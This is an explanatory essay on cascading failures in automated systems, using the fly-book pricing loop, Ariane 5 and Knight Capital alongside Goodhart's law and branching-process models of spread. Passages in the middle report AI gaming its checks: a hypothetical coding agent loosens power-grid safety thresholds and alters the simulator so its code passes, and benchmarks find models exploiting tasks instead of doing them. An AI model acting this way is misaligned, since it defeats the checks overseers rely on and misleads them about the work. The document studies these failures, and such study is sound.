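# Cascading failures in automated systems whose goals were reasonable when they were designed

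## Two pricing programs and the basic terms

A cascading failure is a chain of failures in a connected system, in which one part fails or reacts badly and causes the next to do the same. Power grids, computer networks and financial markets have all had them. Such a chain can start without a broken component. An automated system may do exactly what its designers reasonably asked of it and still cause harm when it runs under conditions they did not foresee, alongside other systems that react to it. One of the smallest recorded cases involved two pricing programs and a book about flies.

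### The book

In April 2011 a researcher in the laboratory of Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, went to Amazon to buy a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a classic of developmental biology. The book was published in 1992 and was out of print. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) described a listing with fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91, plus $3.99 for shipping. He first took it for a joke, but both sellers of new copies looked genuine and fairly large (one had over 8,000 customer ratings from the past year, the other over 125,000). When he reloaded the page the next day, both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million.

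The sellers traded as profnath and bordeebook, and Eisen soon worked out how their software set prices. Once a day, profnath's price moved to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's price moved to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The pattern held for another week, until the more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much. According to CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011), the new book cost $976.98 six days after the drop, and Eisen suspected that the price was climbing again.

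The sellers never explained why they chose these rules. CNN asked both of them, and Amazon, and got no answer, so every account of their reasons is an inference. profnath probably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by as little as possible. Multiplying by 0.9983 means asking about $9.98 when a rival asks $10.00. bordeebook's rule is harder to explain, since a seller who always asks more than a visible rival should sell nothing. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook did not have the book. It had a long record of good ratings, for which some buyers will pay extra, and if one of them placed an order, it would have to buy a copy elsewhere and pass it on. Its price would therefore have had to be well above the rival's.

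Gregory (2011), a rare book dealer, gave another explanation in *The Genetics of Book Price Design*. A seller who knows nothing about a book can price it slightly above the competition to suggest a better copy or a better shop. His example is $55 against $50, a markup of 10%. A markup of 27% looks more like one meant to cover the cost of buying the book in and leave a profit, so Eisen's guess is probably the better one. Either way, both rules made commercial sense.

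### The arithmetic

If bordeebook's price is p, one round consists of profnath's program setting its price to 0.9983p and bordeebook's then setting its own to 1.270589 × 0.9983p, or about 1.268p. After n rounds, bordeebook's price is p × 1.268ⁿ. A book that starts at $100 costs about $127 after one round, about $1,080 after ten, and more than $23 million after 52. Nobody recorded the fly book's starting price, but if it was near $100 and the programs ran one round a day, neither seller intervened for more than seven weeks.

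The recorded prices fit these rules very closely. A news report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of failures of automated systems, gives bordeebook's price on the first day as $2,198,177.95. Two rounds of the rules bring that figure to within a dollar of the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen saw at the end of the second day. Ten rounds bring it to $23.7 million. The price peaked ten days after 8 April, the date CNN gives for when Eisen began to watch. The two multiplications explain the whole episode without a buyer or a bug in either program.

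As Eisen noted, the price climbs whenever the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1. It falls when the product is below 1. The table shows how the price of a $100 book changes over 52 rounds under different pairs of rules.

| One program multiplies by | The other multiplies by | Change per round | Price after 52 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9983 | 1.270589 | × 1.268 | about $23.4 million |
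| 0.9983 | 0.9983 | × 0.997 | about $84 |
| 0.75 | 1.270589 | × 0.953 | about $8 |
| 1.270589 | 1.270589 | × 1.614 | about $6.6 trillion |

Two programs with profnath's rule would have lowered the price slowly, taking some 2,700 rounds to reach a cent. Gregory describes this downward race as the usual one, in which many used books end up at a penny and the seller makes money from the shipping charge. More surprisingly, the third row shows that the price also falls when one program uses bordeebook's seemingly reckless markup rule, if its rival undercuts by a quarter. Against a copy that a person has priced by hand at $100, a program with profnath's rule settles at $99.83 and one with bordeebook's rule at $127.06.

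So the fault lies in the combination of the two programs. Each program was also flawed in having no upper limit, which Victor Rosenman, head of the pricing-software firm Feedvisor, told CNN was "a very basic mistake". A ceiling on either program would have stopped the rise. If profnath's had stopped at $150, bordeebook's would have settled at $190.59. But a missing ceiling does harm only when something drives the price up to where the ceiling should have been, and neither rule does that alone.

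Rules of this sort are still common. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) describe them as far more widespread in online trade than AI-based tools, and study them in a laboratory market. Two sellers each design a rule on a dashboard modelled on commercial software. The rules then run against each other for 50 periods, with whole-number prices from 2 to 10, and the cheaper seller makes the sale in each period. The dashboard allows 67,068 rules that differ in behaviour. By computing the profits of every possible pairing, Hillenbrand and colleagues showed that any price from 2 to 10 can persist in equilibrium, where neither seller would earn more by switching to another rule. The dashboard also requires every participant to choose what the rule does when it reaches a limit, a step the two booksellers seem to have skipped.

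### The terms

A *goal* is what designers build or train a system to achieve, whether they write it as a rule, a target, a reward or an instruction. The goal of profnath's program was to stay just below the rival's price, while the seller presumably wanted a profitable sale. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that a system pursues in place of what its designers want. Here the proxy was a fixed ratio to the rival's price. Keeping to this ratio helps to sell the book at $35 or $100, but both programs were still matching their ratios to several decimal places when the price reached $23 million and the book was unsaleable.

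A failed design assumption explains the difference between a price of $100 and one of $23 million. A system's *design assumptions* are the conditions, stated or not, under which pursuing its goal has acceptable results. Both rules depended on the rival's price being set by a person who knew the book, or at least knew what buyers paid, so that it gave some information about the book's worth. But the rival's price was a multiple of the program's own price from the round before, so it gave none. *Deployment*, the use of a system in the world as opposed to its design and testing, exposes such assumptions to conditions that nobody tested. Either program would have passed a test against prices set by hand, but in deployment it faced prices set by another program.

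An *optimising process* is any process that searches for or selects what scores higher on a goal, such as a program, a trained model, a market, or a firm cutting its costs. The two booksellers' programs barely qualify, since they only multiplied one number by another and posted the result. The market around them did more of the optimising, by rewarding sellers who automate. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, followed 1,641 best-selling products over four months and identified 543 sellers who very probably used pricing algorithms. Those sellers had much more customer feedback than the others, a sign of higher sales, and more often won the "Buy Box", the featured offer that accounted for 82% of Amazon's sales. This doesn't show that the software caused their success, because bigger sellers may be more likely to buy it. Either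 way, a small seller who sees that successful sellers automate has a reason to do the same, and each one who does makes it more likely that the next seller's program will be responding to another program's prices.

A *subsystem* is a part of a larger system with its own task and rule for acting. Each pricing program was a subsystem of Amazon's marketplace, and each had an owner, but nobody had designed or tested the two together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the same gap for AI agents, which are AI models that take actions with tools over many steps. When agents from several organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can address.

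*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers of interacting AI systems, describes a feedback loop as one in which a system's output returns as part of its input. It cites the fly book as an amusing and harmless example. In *positive feedback*, a change causes more change in the same direction, whether or not the result is good. Two programs that undercut each other are also in positive feedback, because each price cut leads to another.

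A *cascade* is a chain in which the failure or reaction of one subsystem causes the next to fail or react harmfully. Physicists who study networks usually define it more narrowly. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a process in which a failure in one part of a system leads to further failures in the same and other systems, and these keep spreading. That definition would leave out the two booksellers, whose programs never failed in any ordinary sense, so the wider one includes reactions. The fly book is about the smallest possible cascade, since it involved only two programs reacting to each other's prices.

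### Where the subject comes from

Research on such failures has roots in the study of accidents in heavy industry. In the 1980s researchers in that field, most prominently the sociologist Charles Perrow, argued that some accidents come from several failures that interact in ways nobody anticipated. Later writers, such as the engineer Nancy Leveson, added that accidents can also arise from interactions between parts that are all working. Physicists later studied how failures spread. The review *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007) describes two early models, both from 2002. In Motter and Lai's model, the load of a failed part shifts to others and overloads them. Watts's model treats failures rather like an epidemic. In 2010, Buldyrev and others modeled two networks that depend on each other and found that they can collapse abruptly where a single network would decline gradually.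 Valdez and colleagues warn that these simplified models are meant to show which mechanisms are possible, not to predict what a particular power grid will do. Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, began discussing such failures around the time of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which included a scenario in which automated systems fail one after another.

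### Two questions

All of this work concerns why a goal that was sound when its designers chose it turns harmful, and why the harm spreads.

The ratio was a good guide to a sensible price for the fly book as long as the rival's price came from outside the loop, but it became worthless once that price was part of the loop. The failure spread very little. Fifteen used copies stayed on sale from $35.54, so a biologist who needed the book could still get one. None of the accounts mentions a buyer at the high price, or any other listing that the two programs disturbed. The loop ran only once a day, so a person had weeks to notice, and one new price brought the listing back to about $106.

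Other systems lack some or all of these protections. Rosenman told CNN that automated prices may change a few times an hour. At three rounds an hour, the same 52 rounds would take less than a day. Loops can also have more than two members. Eisen expected stranger results with more than two sellers, and thought an observer would find them harder to analyze.

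## When a reasonable goal stops being reasonable

A goal is reasonable at design time if pursuing it gives good results across the conditions its designers had reason to expect. It fails in deployment when conditions leave that range, or when a system pursues the goal harder than anyone had reason to expect. The fly book's pricing rules failed for the first reason. Both set sensible prices against a rival who priced by hand, but each ended up facing a rival that priced automatically.

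The most important words here are "had reason to expect". They cover what the designers knew and what they could have found out with reasonable effort, whether or not they thought of it. For example, a team that could have looked up how fast its rocket would fly had reason to expect that speed, even if it never checked.

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) presents a closely related idea in machine learning. It treats the reward function a designer writes, the formula that scores a system's behaviour in training, as evidence of what she wants only in the setting she had in mind. In its example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that crosses terrain. She thinks only of places without lava, and her formula gives lava an arbitrary value. A formula with a heavy penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour everywhere she considered, so she could not have learned from anything she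 saw that hers was wrong.

### When the conditions change

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions that designers prepared a system for and those it meets. Its effect is easiest to see as a change in expected value. Take the value v(c) of pursuing the goal in each condition c, multiply it by the probability of that condition, and add up the results:

expected value at design = Σ P_design(c) × v(c)

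expected value in deployment = Σ P_deployment(c) × v(c)

Suppose Alice had allowed for a little lava. Each finished trip is worth 1, and each trip that ends in lava is worth −100. If lava lies on one path in 1,000, the average trip is worth 0.999 − 0.1, or about 0.9, and "take the shortest path" is a good goal. If the robot moves to a place where lava lies on one path in 20, the average trip is worth 0.95 − 5, or about −4. The break-even point is one path in 101. The robot, its goal and the value of each outcome haven't changed, but lava is now common enough to make the goal a bad one.

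Testing might not reveal this problem. If one path in 1,000 meets lava, a trial of 200 trips has about a four-in-five chance of encountering none. The robot would then pass, and the result would be accurate for the first place, but it would be almost no help in predicting how the robot would behave in the second.

### When a system pursues the goal too hard

A goal can also fail because a process optimises its proxy much harder than anyone did when the designers chose it. This is *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noted in 1975 that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once people try to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways this happens into four kinds.

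*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest kind. A proxy is usually the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will, on average, play less well than their height suggests. If the goal and the noise both follow bell curves centred on zero, and the goal's variance is three times the noise's, then the average true value is 7.5 for a score of 10 and 22.5 for a score of 30. Choosing a higher score still gives a better result on average, though not as good as the score suggests.

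In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. This can happen because the designers fitted a simple rule that was only approximately right, or because the underlying process changes, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can withstand and it starts to read too low.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when acting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention windmills, which change the wind speeds that the builder used to place them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, gives an example closer to AI. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good, but learning to write longer answers does not in itself make a model more informative.

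*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people or programs with goals of their own. The usual example is a possibly invented story from colonial India in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and some people began to breed them.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of this scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that "regressional" doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection matters here because regressional Goodhart alone never turns a reasonable goal into a harmful one, since pursuing the goal further still helps a little.

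Extremal Goodhart can make a reasonable goal unreasonable. Suppose a monitoring program is meant to help its operators, and it uses x, the number of warnings it sends them each day, as a proxy for how much it helps. Suppose also that each extra warning distracts the operators a little more than the last, and that the true value of x warnings is x − x²/20.

| Warnings (proxy x) | True value | Approximate value of one more warning |
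|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | +0.9 |
| 2 | 1.8 | +0.8 |
| 5 | 3.75 | +0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | −1 |
| 30 | −15 | −2 |

Designers who tried one or two warnings a day would find that the proxy matched the true value to within about 10%, and would reasonably adopt it. The squared term is already present, but too small to notice. Manheim and Garrabrant call this "model insufficiency". A program that keeps raising x passes the best point at 10, has lost the whole benefit by 20, and at 30 does three times as much harm as the greatest possible benefit. The proxy keeps rising throughout, so it gives no sign of trouble. A designer who had tried five warnings a day would have found a true value of 3.75 instead of the proxy's 5, and might have guessed the rest of the curve. Even a ceiling of 15, well past the best point, would help, because the true value there is also 3.75.

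Over-optimisation isn't always harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which is wrong by a constant amount still ranks every option correctly, so selecting the highest scorer does no damage however many options there are. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, or how often very large errors occur. If they are common enough, a very high score is more likely to come from a large error than from a large amount of what the proxy is meant to measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm.

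Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign case, in which the proxy stops being informative among the top scores but the goal keeps rising. They also found an exception to the idea that large errors are the danger. In one of their models, where large errors go with small true values, the goal collapses faster when very large errors are rarer. The size of a proxy's error is therefore not enough to judge the risk. Designers also need to know which options the error favours, and they seldom know this.

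*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal that scores only outcomes does worse than an agent that acts without any knowledge. To avoid this, the goal would have to carry at least D/p bits of information about what the designers want. Here p is a capable agent's chance of success when it aims for the outcome it is most likely to achieve, and D grows with the gap between safe performance and what an agent achieves by maximising an arbitrary goal. An "outcome" is the whole future record of a system, so p is tiny, and the designers might have to describe millions or billions of acceptable futures. But the paper also proves what it calls Goldilocks' Law, which states that however little information the designers supply, some proxy goal improves on the starting point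 if it is pursued gently enough. The warnings example follows the same pattern, with a gain at 5 and a disaster at 30.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software. Its score depends on the number of outages and on passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The proof makes the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. The paper relaxes this only by allowing groups of outcomes to share a value. Human preferences are surely more structured than that, so the theorem is better evidence of where the danger comes from than of how close any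 current system is to it.

The two routes to failure, over-optimisation and distribution shift, overlap. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation drives a model towards outputs that were rare in its evaluator's training data, where the score no longer tracks quality. Over-optimisation is therefore a distribution shift that the system causes itself, which makes it harder to check for in advance. A team can ask how a new site differs from the old one, but if it switches to a stronger model and keeps the same goal, the goal may fail even though nothing in the surroundings has changed.

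### Ariane 5

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, lasted about 40 seconds. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), an independent board traced the failure to a chain of decisions, nearly all of which had made sense for an older rocket.

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software, with one active and the other on standby, and their design came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The software included an alignment function, which works out the unit's orientation while the rocket stands on the pad but gives meaningless results after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could halt the countdown in its last seconds and restart without a new alignment. Alignment took 45 minutes or more, so skipping it let the team still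 use a short launch window, as they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature. The project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4, and the board presumed this was because changing software that worked seemed unwise.

One of this function's outputs was the "horizontal bias", which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which causes an error if the value is above 32,767. The engineers had analysed the code for this risk, found seven vulnerable variables and protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because the computer had a workload target of at most 80% and because they reasoned that these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. Their reasoning was correct for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built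 up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value became too large for the standby unit, which shut down its processor, as the specification required after any such error. The active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later, and the rocket's main computer had no working spare to switch to. The active unit then transmitted diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the nozzles of the boosters, and then of the main engine, to their extreme positions to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, began to break up, and destroyed itself, as its designers intended in such a case.

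The design goals were largely reasonable for Ariane 4. The alignment function prevented missed launch windows, and leaving out an unnecessary check saved computing time. Shutting down after an error also made sense if errors came from random hardware faults, because a healthy spare would take over. The board found that this assumption ran through the whole Ariane programme. The assumption fails when both units share a software flaw (a common-cause failure), and on Ariane 5 the shutdown rule switched off two units with nothing physically wrong with them. Even for Ariane 4, the reasoning was less thorough than the good record suggests. The board found that nobody had fully analysed what values the horizontal bias might take after lift-off.

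For Ariane 5, the same choices failed the test years before the launch. The faster trajectory was part of the project's own plan, but the partners agreed to leave the trajectory data out of the requirements for the inertial units. The board found no evidence that anyone had used such data to check the three unprotected variables. Reusing a component is a new design decision, with a new range of conditions to expect. Ariane 5 left the old range in one step, unlike the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, whose safety margins shrank over several changes.

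### Knight Capital

In 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, acquired positions that cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed that morning in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The fault lay in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old function in it, called Power Peg, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to another place in the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked, though it would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was full.

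This caused no problems for seven years. In July 2012, Knight installed new code so its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that used to switch on Power Peg. The flag started the new function on servers with the new code, but it would start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

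When trading began, the eighth server sent out small orders without stopping. The 212 customer orders resulted in some 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want and owed another $3.15 billion of stock it had sold but didn't own. Its staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, since undoing the latest change is a sensible habit when software misbehaves. But the new code was the only thing keeping Power Peg switched off, so those servers also began sending orders without stopping.

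Knight fits the definition less well than Ariane 5. Power Peg's goal was reasonable in 2003, assuming the counter would stop it, but Knight itself made that assumption false in 2005. From then on, Power Peg was broken, though nobody was running it. Reusing the flag was reasonable only if the old code was gone from every server. The loss became so large because Knight had no automatic limit on its total exposure. The account where the stray trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but no automated control enforced it. The SEC (2013) separately announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case. Some AI trading systems lack a similar control. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, checked seven such systems with published code and found that none enforces a position limit outside the language model.

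### Failures that look similar

Two questions separate these cases. The first is whether the results would have been good if the system had pursued exactly the goal its designers gave it, in the conditions it actually met. If so, the goal is not at fault. That is true of a plain bug like Power Peg after 2005, since a program that did stop when an order was full would have cost Knight nothing, and of most misuse, where a person turns a sound system to a harmful end. If the results would have been bad, the second question is whether the goal would have given good results in the conditions the designers had reason to expect. If so, it was a reasonable goal that failed. Otherwise, it was bad from the start.

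*Reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score by means its designers didn't want, is often a case of a reasonable goal failing. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines it as optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a baseline policy, and ending up with a lower true reward than that baseline. For example, a higher average traffic speed goes with shorter commutes when typical humans are driving, but a system trained to raise the average speed did worse on the true measure than those drivers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition covers only proxies that were reasonable to optimise. In this sense, "reward hacking" means over-optimisation by a trained system, but people also use the term more loosely, for scores that were poor guides from the beginning.

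In the classic experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised language models against a learned reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the answers could eventually get worse when scored by a stronger reward model. This happened both when they trained the language model on the score and when they only picked the highest-scoring of many answers.

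Later tests use models that act with tools. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often such models exploited a task instead of doing it, and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Both Claude models still succeeded on more than 86% of the tasks, so most tasks could be done without cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on a task where the score could differ from the real aim. Some models began cheating when the true reward stopped rising, and others when it dropped. This roughly matches the warnings example, since the score can still go up after honest gains run out. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had three models play long series of text games. They often needed several games to find a hack, so a short test could miss the behaviour. Once a model had used a hack, it almost always did so again.

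*Goal misgeneralisation* is a different failure, in which a trained system learns a goal that fits its training but is not the one its designers meant. In the standard example, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) retells, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The underlying problem is that two goals can lead to identical behaviour throughout training but different behaviour outside it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity", and Alice's two formulas are an example of it.

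Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, produced the same failure in language models. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and rewarded models for correct answers, but always put the correct answer at option A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing, and the model chose A 94% of the time. Some larger Qwen2.5 models kept their high accuracy.

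Some models could still work out the correct number but chose A anyway. Qwen2.5-3B did this on about 66% of questions according to a language model acting as judge, but a simple check for the right number in the model's working gave only 19%, so the true rate is uncertain. The bias towards A could also carry over to quite different questions. In a case study of a single prompt, Mishra and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to choose between a harmful option and honest work. The model chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that was option A, and in none when it was option B.

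The goal "choose the correct answer" would have worked well on the shuffled questions, but the model had learned a different goal, so rewriting the intended one would not have helped. Mishra and colleagues needed training questions on which the two goals led to different answers, and even 200 further steps of training on shuffled questions repaired some models only partly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found similar persistence in 108 agents that they trained to reach coloured shapes in mazes. When the agents met unfamiliar pairs of objects, they showed fairly consistent preferences, and they still valued features of the first object they had learned to seek, even after further training on another. The goal a system pursues outside its training can therefore depend on stages of that training that its present owners no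 longer think about.

### Hindsight

Whether a goal was reasonable should be judged by what the designers knew at the time and which tests they could have run. This standard addresses two fair concerns. One is that people decide what was reasonable only afterwards, when every missing check looks obvious because a rocket has exploded. The other is that the word "reasonable" lets designers off, since nearly everyone who builds something harmful can claim to have had good reasons.

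The Ariane inquiry board concluded that a ground test of an inertial unit would have exposed the fault. The supplier could have fed the unit simulated acceleration signals for the planned flight while a turntable imitated the rocket's rotation. The project had also planned to include the real units in its simulations of the complete flight, but dropped the idea in 1992. Its reasons were that the units had already qualified on their own, that the test signals would not be precise enough, that only a model could simulate failures of the units, and that the simulator ran on a slower cycle. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still thought the decision was wrong, because a less precise test of the whole system would have been more useful than a precise one without the units.

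Hindsight makes the overflow look easier to spot than it was. The board acknowledged that reviews in a programme of this size deal with thousands of potential failures and that design errors of this type are hard to spot. But the engineers could have found the error without spotting it in a review, by running the kind of test their plan had once included with their own trajectory as input.

From about 8 a.m. on the day of the accident, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. This is the most damning detail of the case but perhaps the least fair to hold against Knight, because the firm had not designed the messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The earlier omissions are harder to defend. A second technician could have checked eight servers in very little time, and a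 retest in 2005 could have found that Power Peg no longer stopped. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly went on using test data after the market opened and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault but, the SEC found, did not ask more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders from other causes.

The definition applies to a particular decision at a particular date, so it doesn't excuse later decisions. Leaving the horizontal bias unprotected was defensible on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. The definition is easier to apply when designers write down their assumptions. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wanted every critical device to have a written statement of its operating limits, and thought that one for the inertial unit would have revealed the conflict with the new trajectory.

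Such a statement is practical for a unit whose limit is a single number, but much less so for an AI agent that may encounter almost any situation. Marklund and colleagues observe that designers can usually patch a goal against a particular failure once they have identified it, but that there are far too many possible failures to list beforehand. Designers who know that their list is incomplete have reason to expect conditions that are not on it, so it is hard to call a goal reasonable if they let a system pursue it without any limit. An enforced cap on Knight's total exposure would have stopped the trading early, even if nobody had foreseen Power Peg.

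## How one failure sets off others

Knight Capital's staff spread a fault from one server to the other seven by removing the new code from those seven. Most cascades spread without human action, because the parts already depend on each other for power, data or capacity. How far a failure spreads depends mainly on how many further failures each one causes, and on whether that number changes as the cascade continues.

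### The spread factor

The simplest model of spread is a *branching process*, which researchers also use for epidemics and family trees. Each failure causes a random number of further failures, each of those does the same, and the cascade stops when a generation has none. The *spread factor*, written λ, is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. A single failure leads on average to λ failures in the next generation, λ² in the one after, and so on. If λ is below 1, the expected total, counting the original failure, is

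1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

If each failure directly causes λ others on average, and λ is below 1, a single initial failure leads to an average total of 1/(1 − λ) failures, including itself. This total is 2 at λ = 0.5, 10 at λ = 0.9 and 100 at λ = 0.99. A small rise in λ therefore matters much more when λ is already high. Going from 0.5 to 0.59 adds less than half a failure to the average, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90.

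At λ = 1, each generation of failures is on average as large as the one before, so the expected total number of failures has no limit. Many failures still cause no others. If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption, the probability of this is e^(−λ), or 37% at λ = 1. Above 1, chance alone won't end every cascade. About 18% of cascades would continue indefinitely at λ = 1.1, and 58% at λ = 1.5. In a real system, these end only when few parts are left to fail or when something lowers λ. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies a similar threshold to fleets of AI agents, though with purely illustrative numbers.

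When λ, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes, is 0.9, a cascade contains 10 failures on average, but about 41% of failures cause no others. An operator who has seen a few isolated failures has therefore learned little about whether λ is 0.5 or 0.9.

Power grids offer some of the best data on cascades, because utilities record the minute at which each transmission line drops out. In *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, Ren and Dobson (2008) studied nine years of outages on a grid of about 200 lines. They counted an outage as the start of a new cascade if it came more than an hour after the last one, and as a new stage of the same cascade if the gap was between a minute and an hour. Of 396 outages, 296 were initial and 100 followed from others, so λ, the average number of further outages each outage led to, was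 100/396, or about 0.25. From λ and the record of initial outages, the model predicted cascade sizes well enough to pass a statistical test.

In *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, Dobson and Carreras (2010) used a larger record to show that the spread factor, λ, is not constant. They sorted 8,864 outages into 5,227 cascades and found that λ was 0.18 in the first step, 0.38 in the second and 0.52 in the third, then levelled off at roughly 0.75. The overall average was 0.29 because most outages happen early. If λ had stayed at 0.29, the 6,254 initial outages would have led to about 0.03 outages at step 10, but the utility recorded 31. The model matched the data once Dobson and Carreras let λ rise.

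*Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (Dobson, 2018) found the same acceleration in 14 years of data. The probability that a cascade had k generations was roughly proportional to 1/k³, so the longer a cascade had lasted, the more likely it was to continue. About 0.5% of cascades reached ten generations. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) fitted the same kind of curve to the number of lines lost in very fast sequences and found almost the same slope in two US grids.

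In storms, 3.7% of Dobson's cascades reached ten generations, compared with 0.4% at other times. Part of this difference probably comes from the method, which relies on timing alone. If a storm brings down two lines ten minutes apart, the method counts the second outage as a result of the first, even though the storm caused both, making them a common-cause failure. Ren and Dobson say the model is not meant to identify which outage caused which. The measured λ therefore probably overstates true spread in bad weather. But λ also rises along the cascade in the data without storms, so weather can't fully explain the increase.

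### Load that moves to the survivors

One likely reason for the rise is that the parts still working have to take over the load of those that failed. For example, a system might have ten servers that can each handle 100 requests a second, and a load balancer that divides the work equally among those still running.

| Load on each of ten servers | On nine | On eight | On seven | Failures they survive |
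|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 83.3 | 93.8 | 107.1 | 2 |
| 85 | 94.4 | 106.3 | | 1 |
| 95 | 105.6 | | | 0 |

At a load of 75, the first two failures cause no others. The third overloads all seven remaining servers, and each one that drops out adds to the load on the rest. An engineer who estimated λ from the first two failures would get zero. Dividing the work equally is a sensible rule throughout, because it keeps every request served as long as the group has enough capacity. Raising the load from 75 to 95 gets 27% more work out of the same servers, so operators are tempted to do it, but the group can then no longer absorb even one failure.

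In most real networks the load doesn't divide so evenly. *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) models a network in which every pair of nodes exchanges traffic along the shortest route. A node's load is the number of these routes that pass through it, and its capacity is (1 + α) times its initial load, so α measures its safety margin. The ten servers have an α of about 0.33 at a load of 75 and 0.05 at 95. When a node fails, traffic takes new routes and may overload nodes far away.

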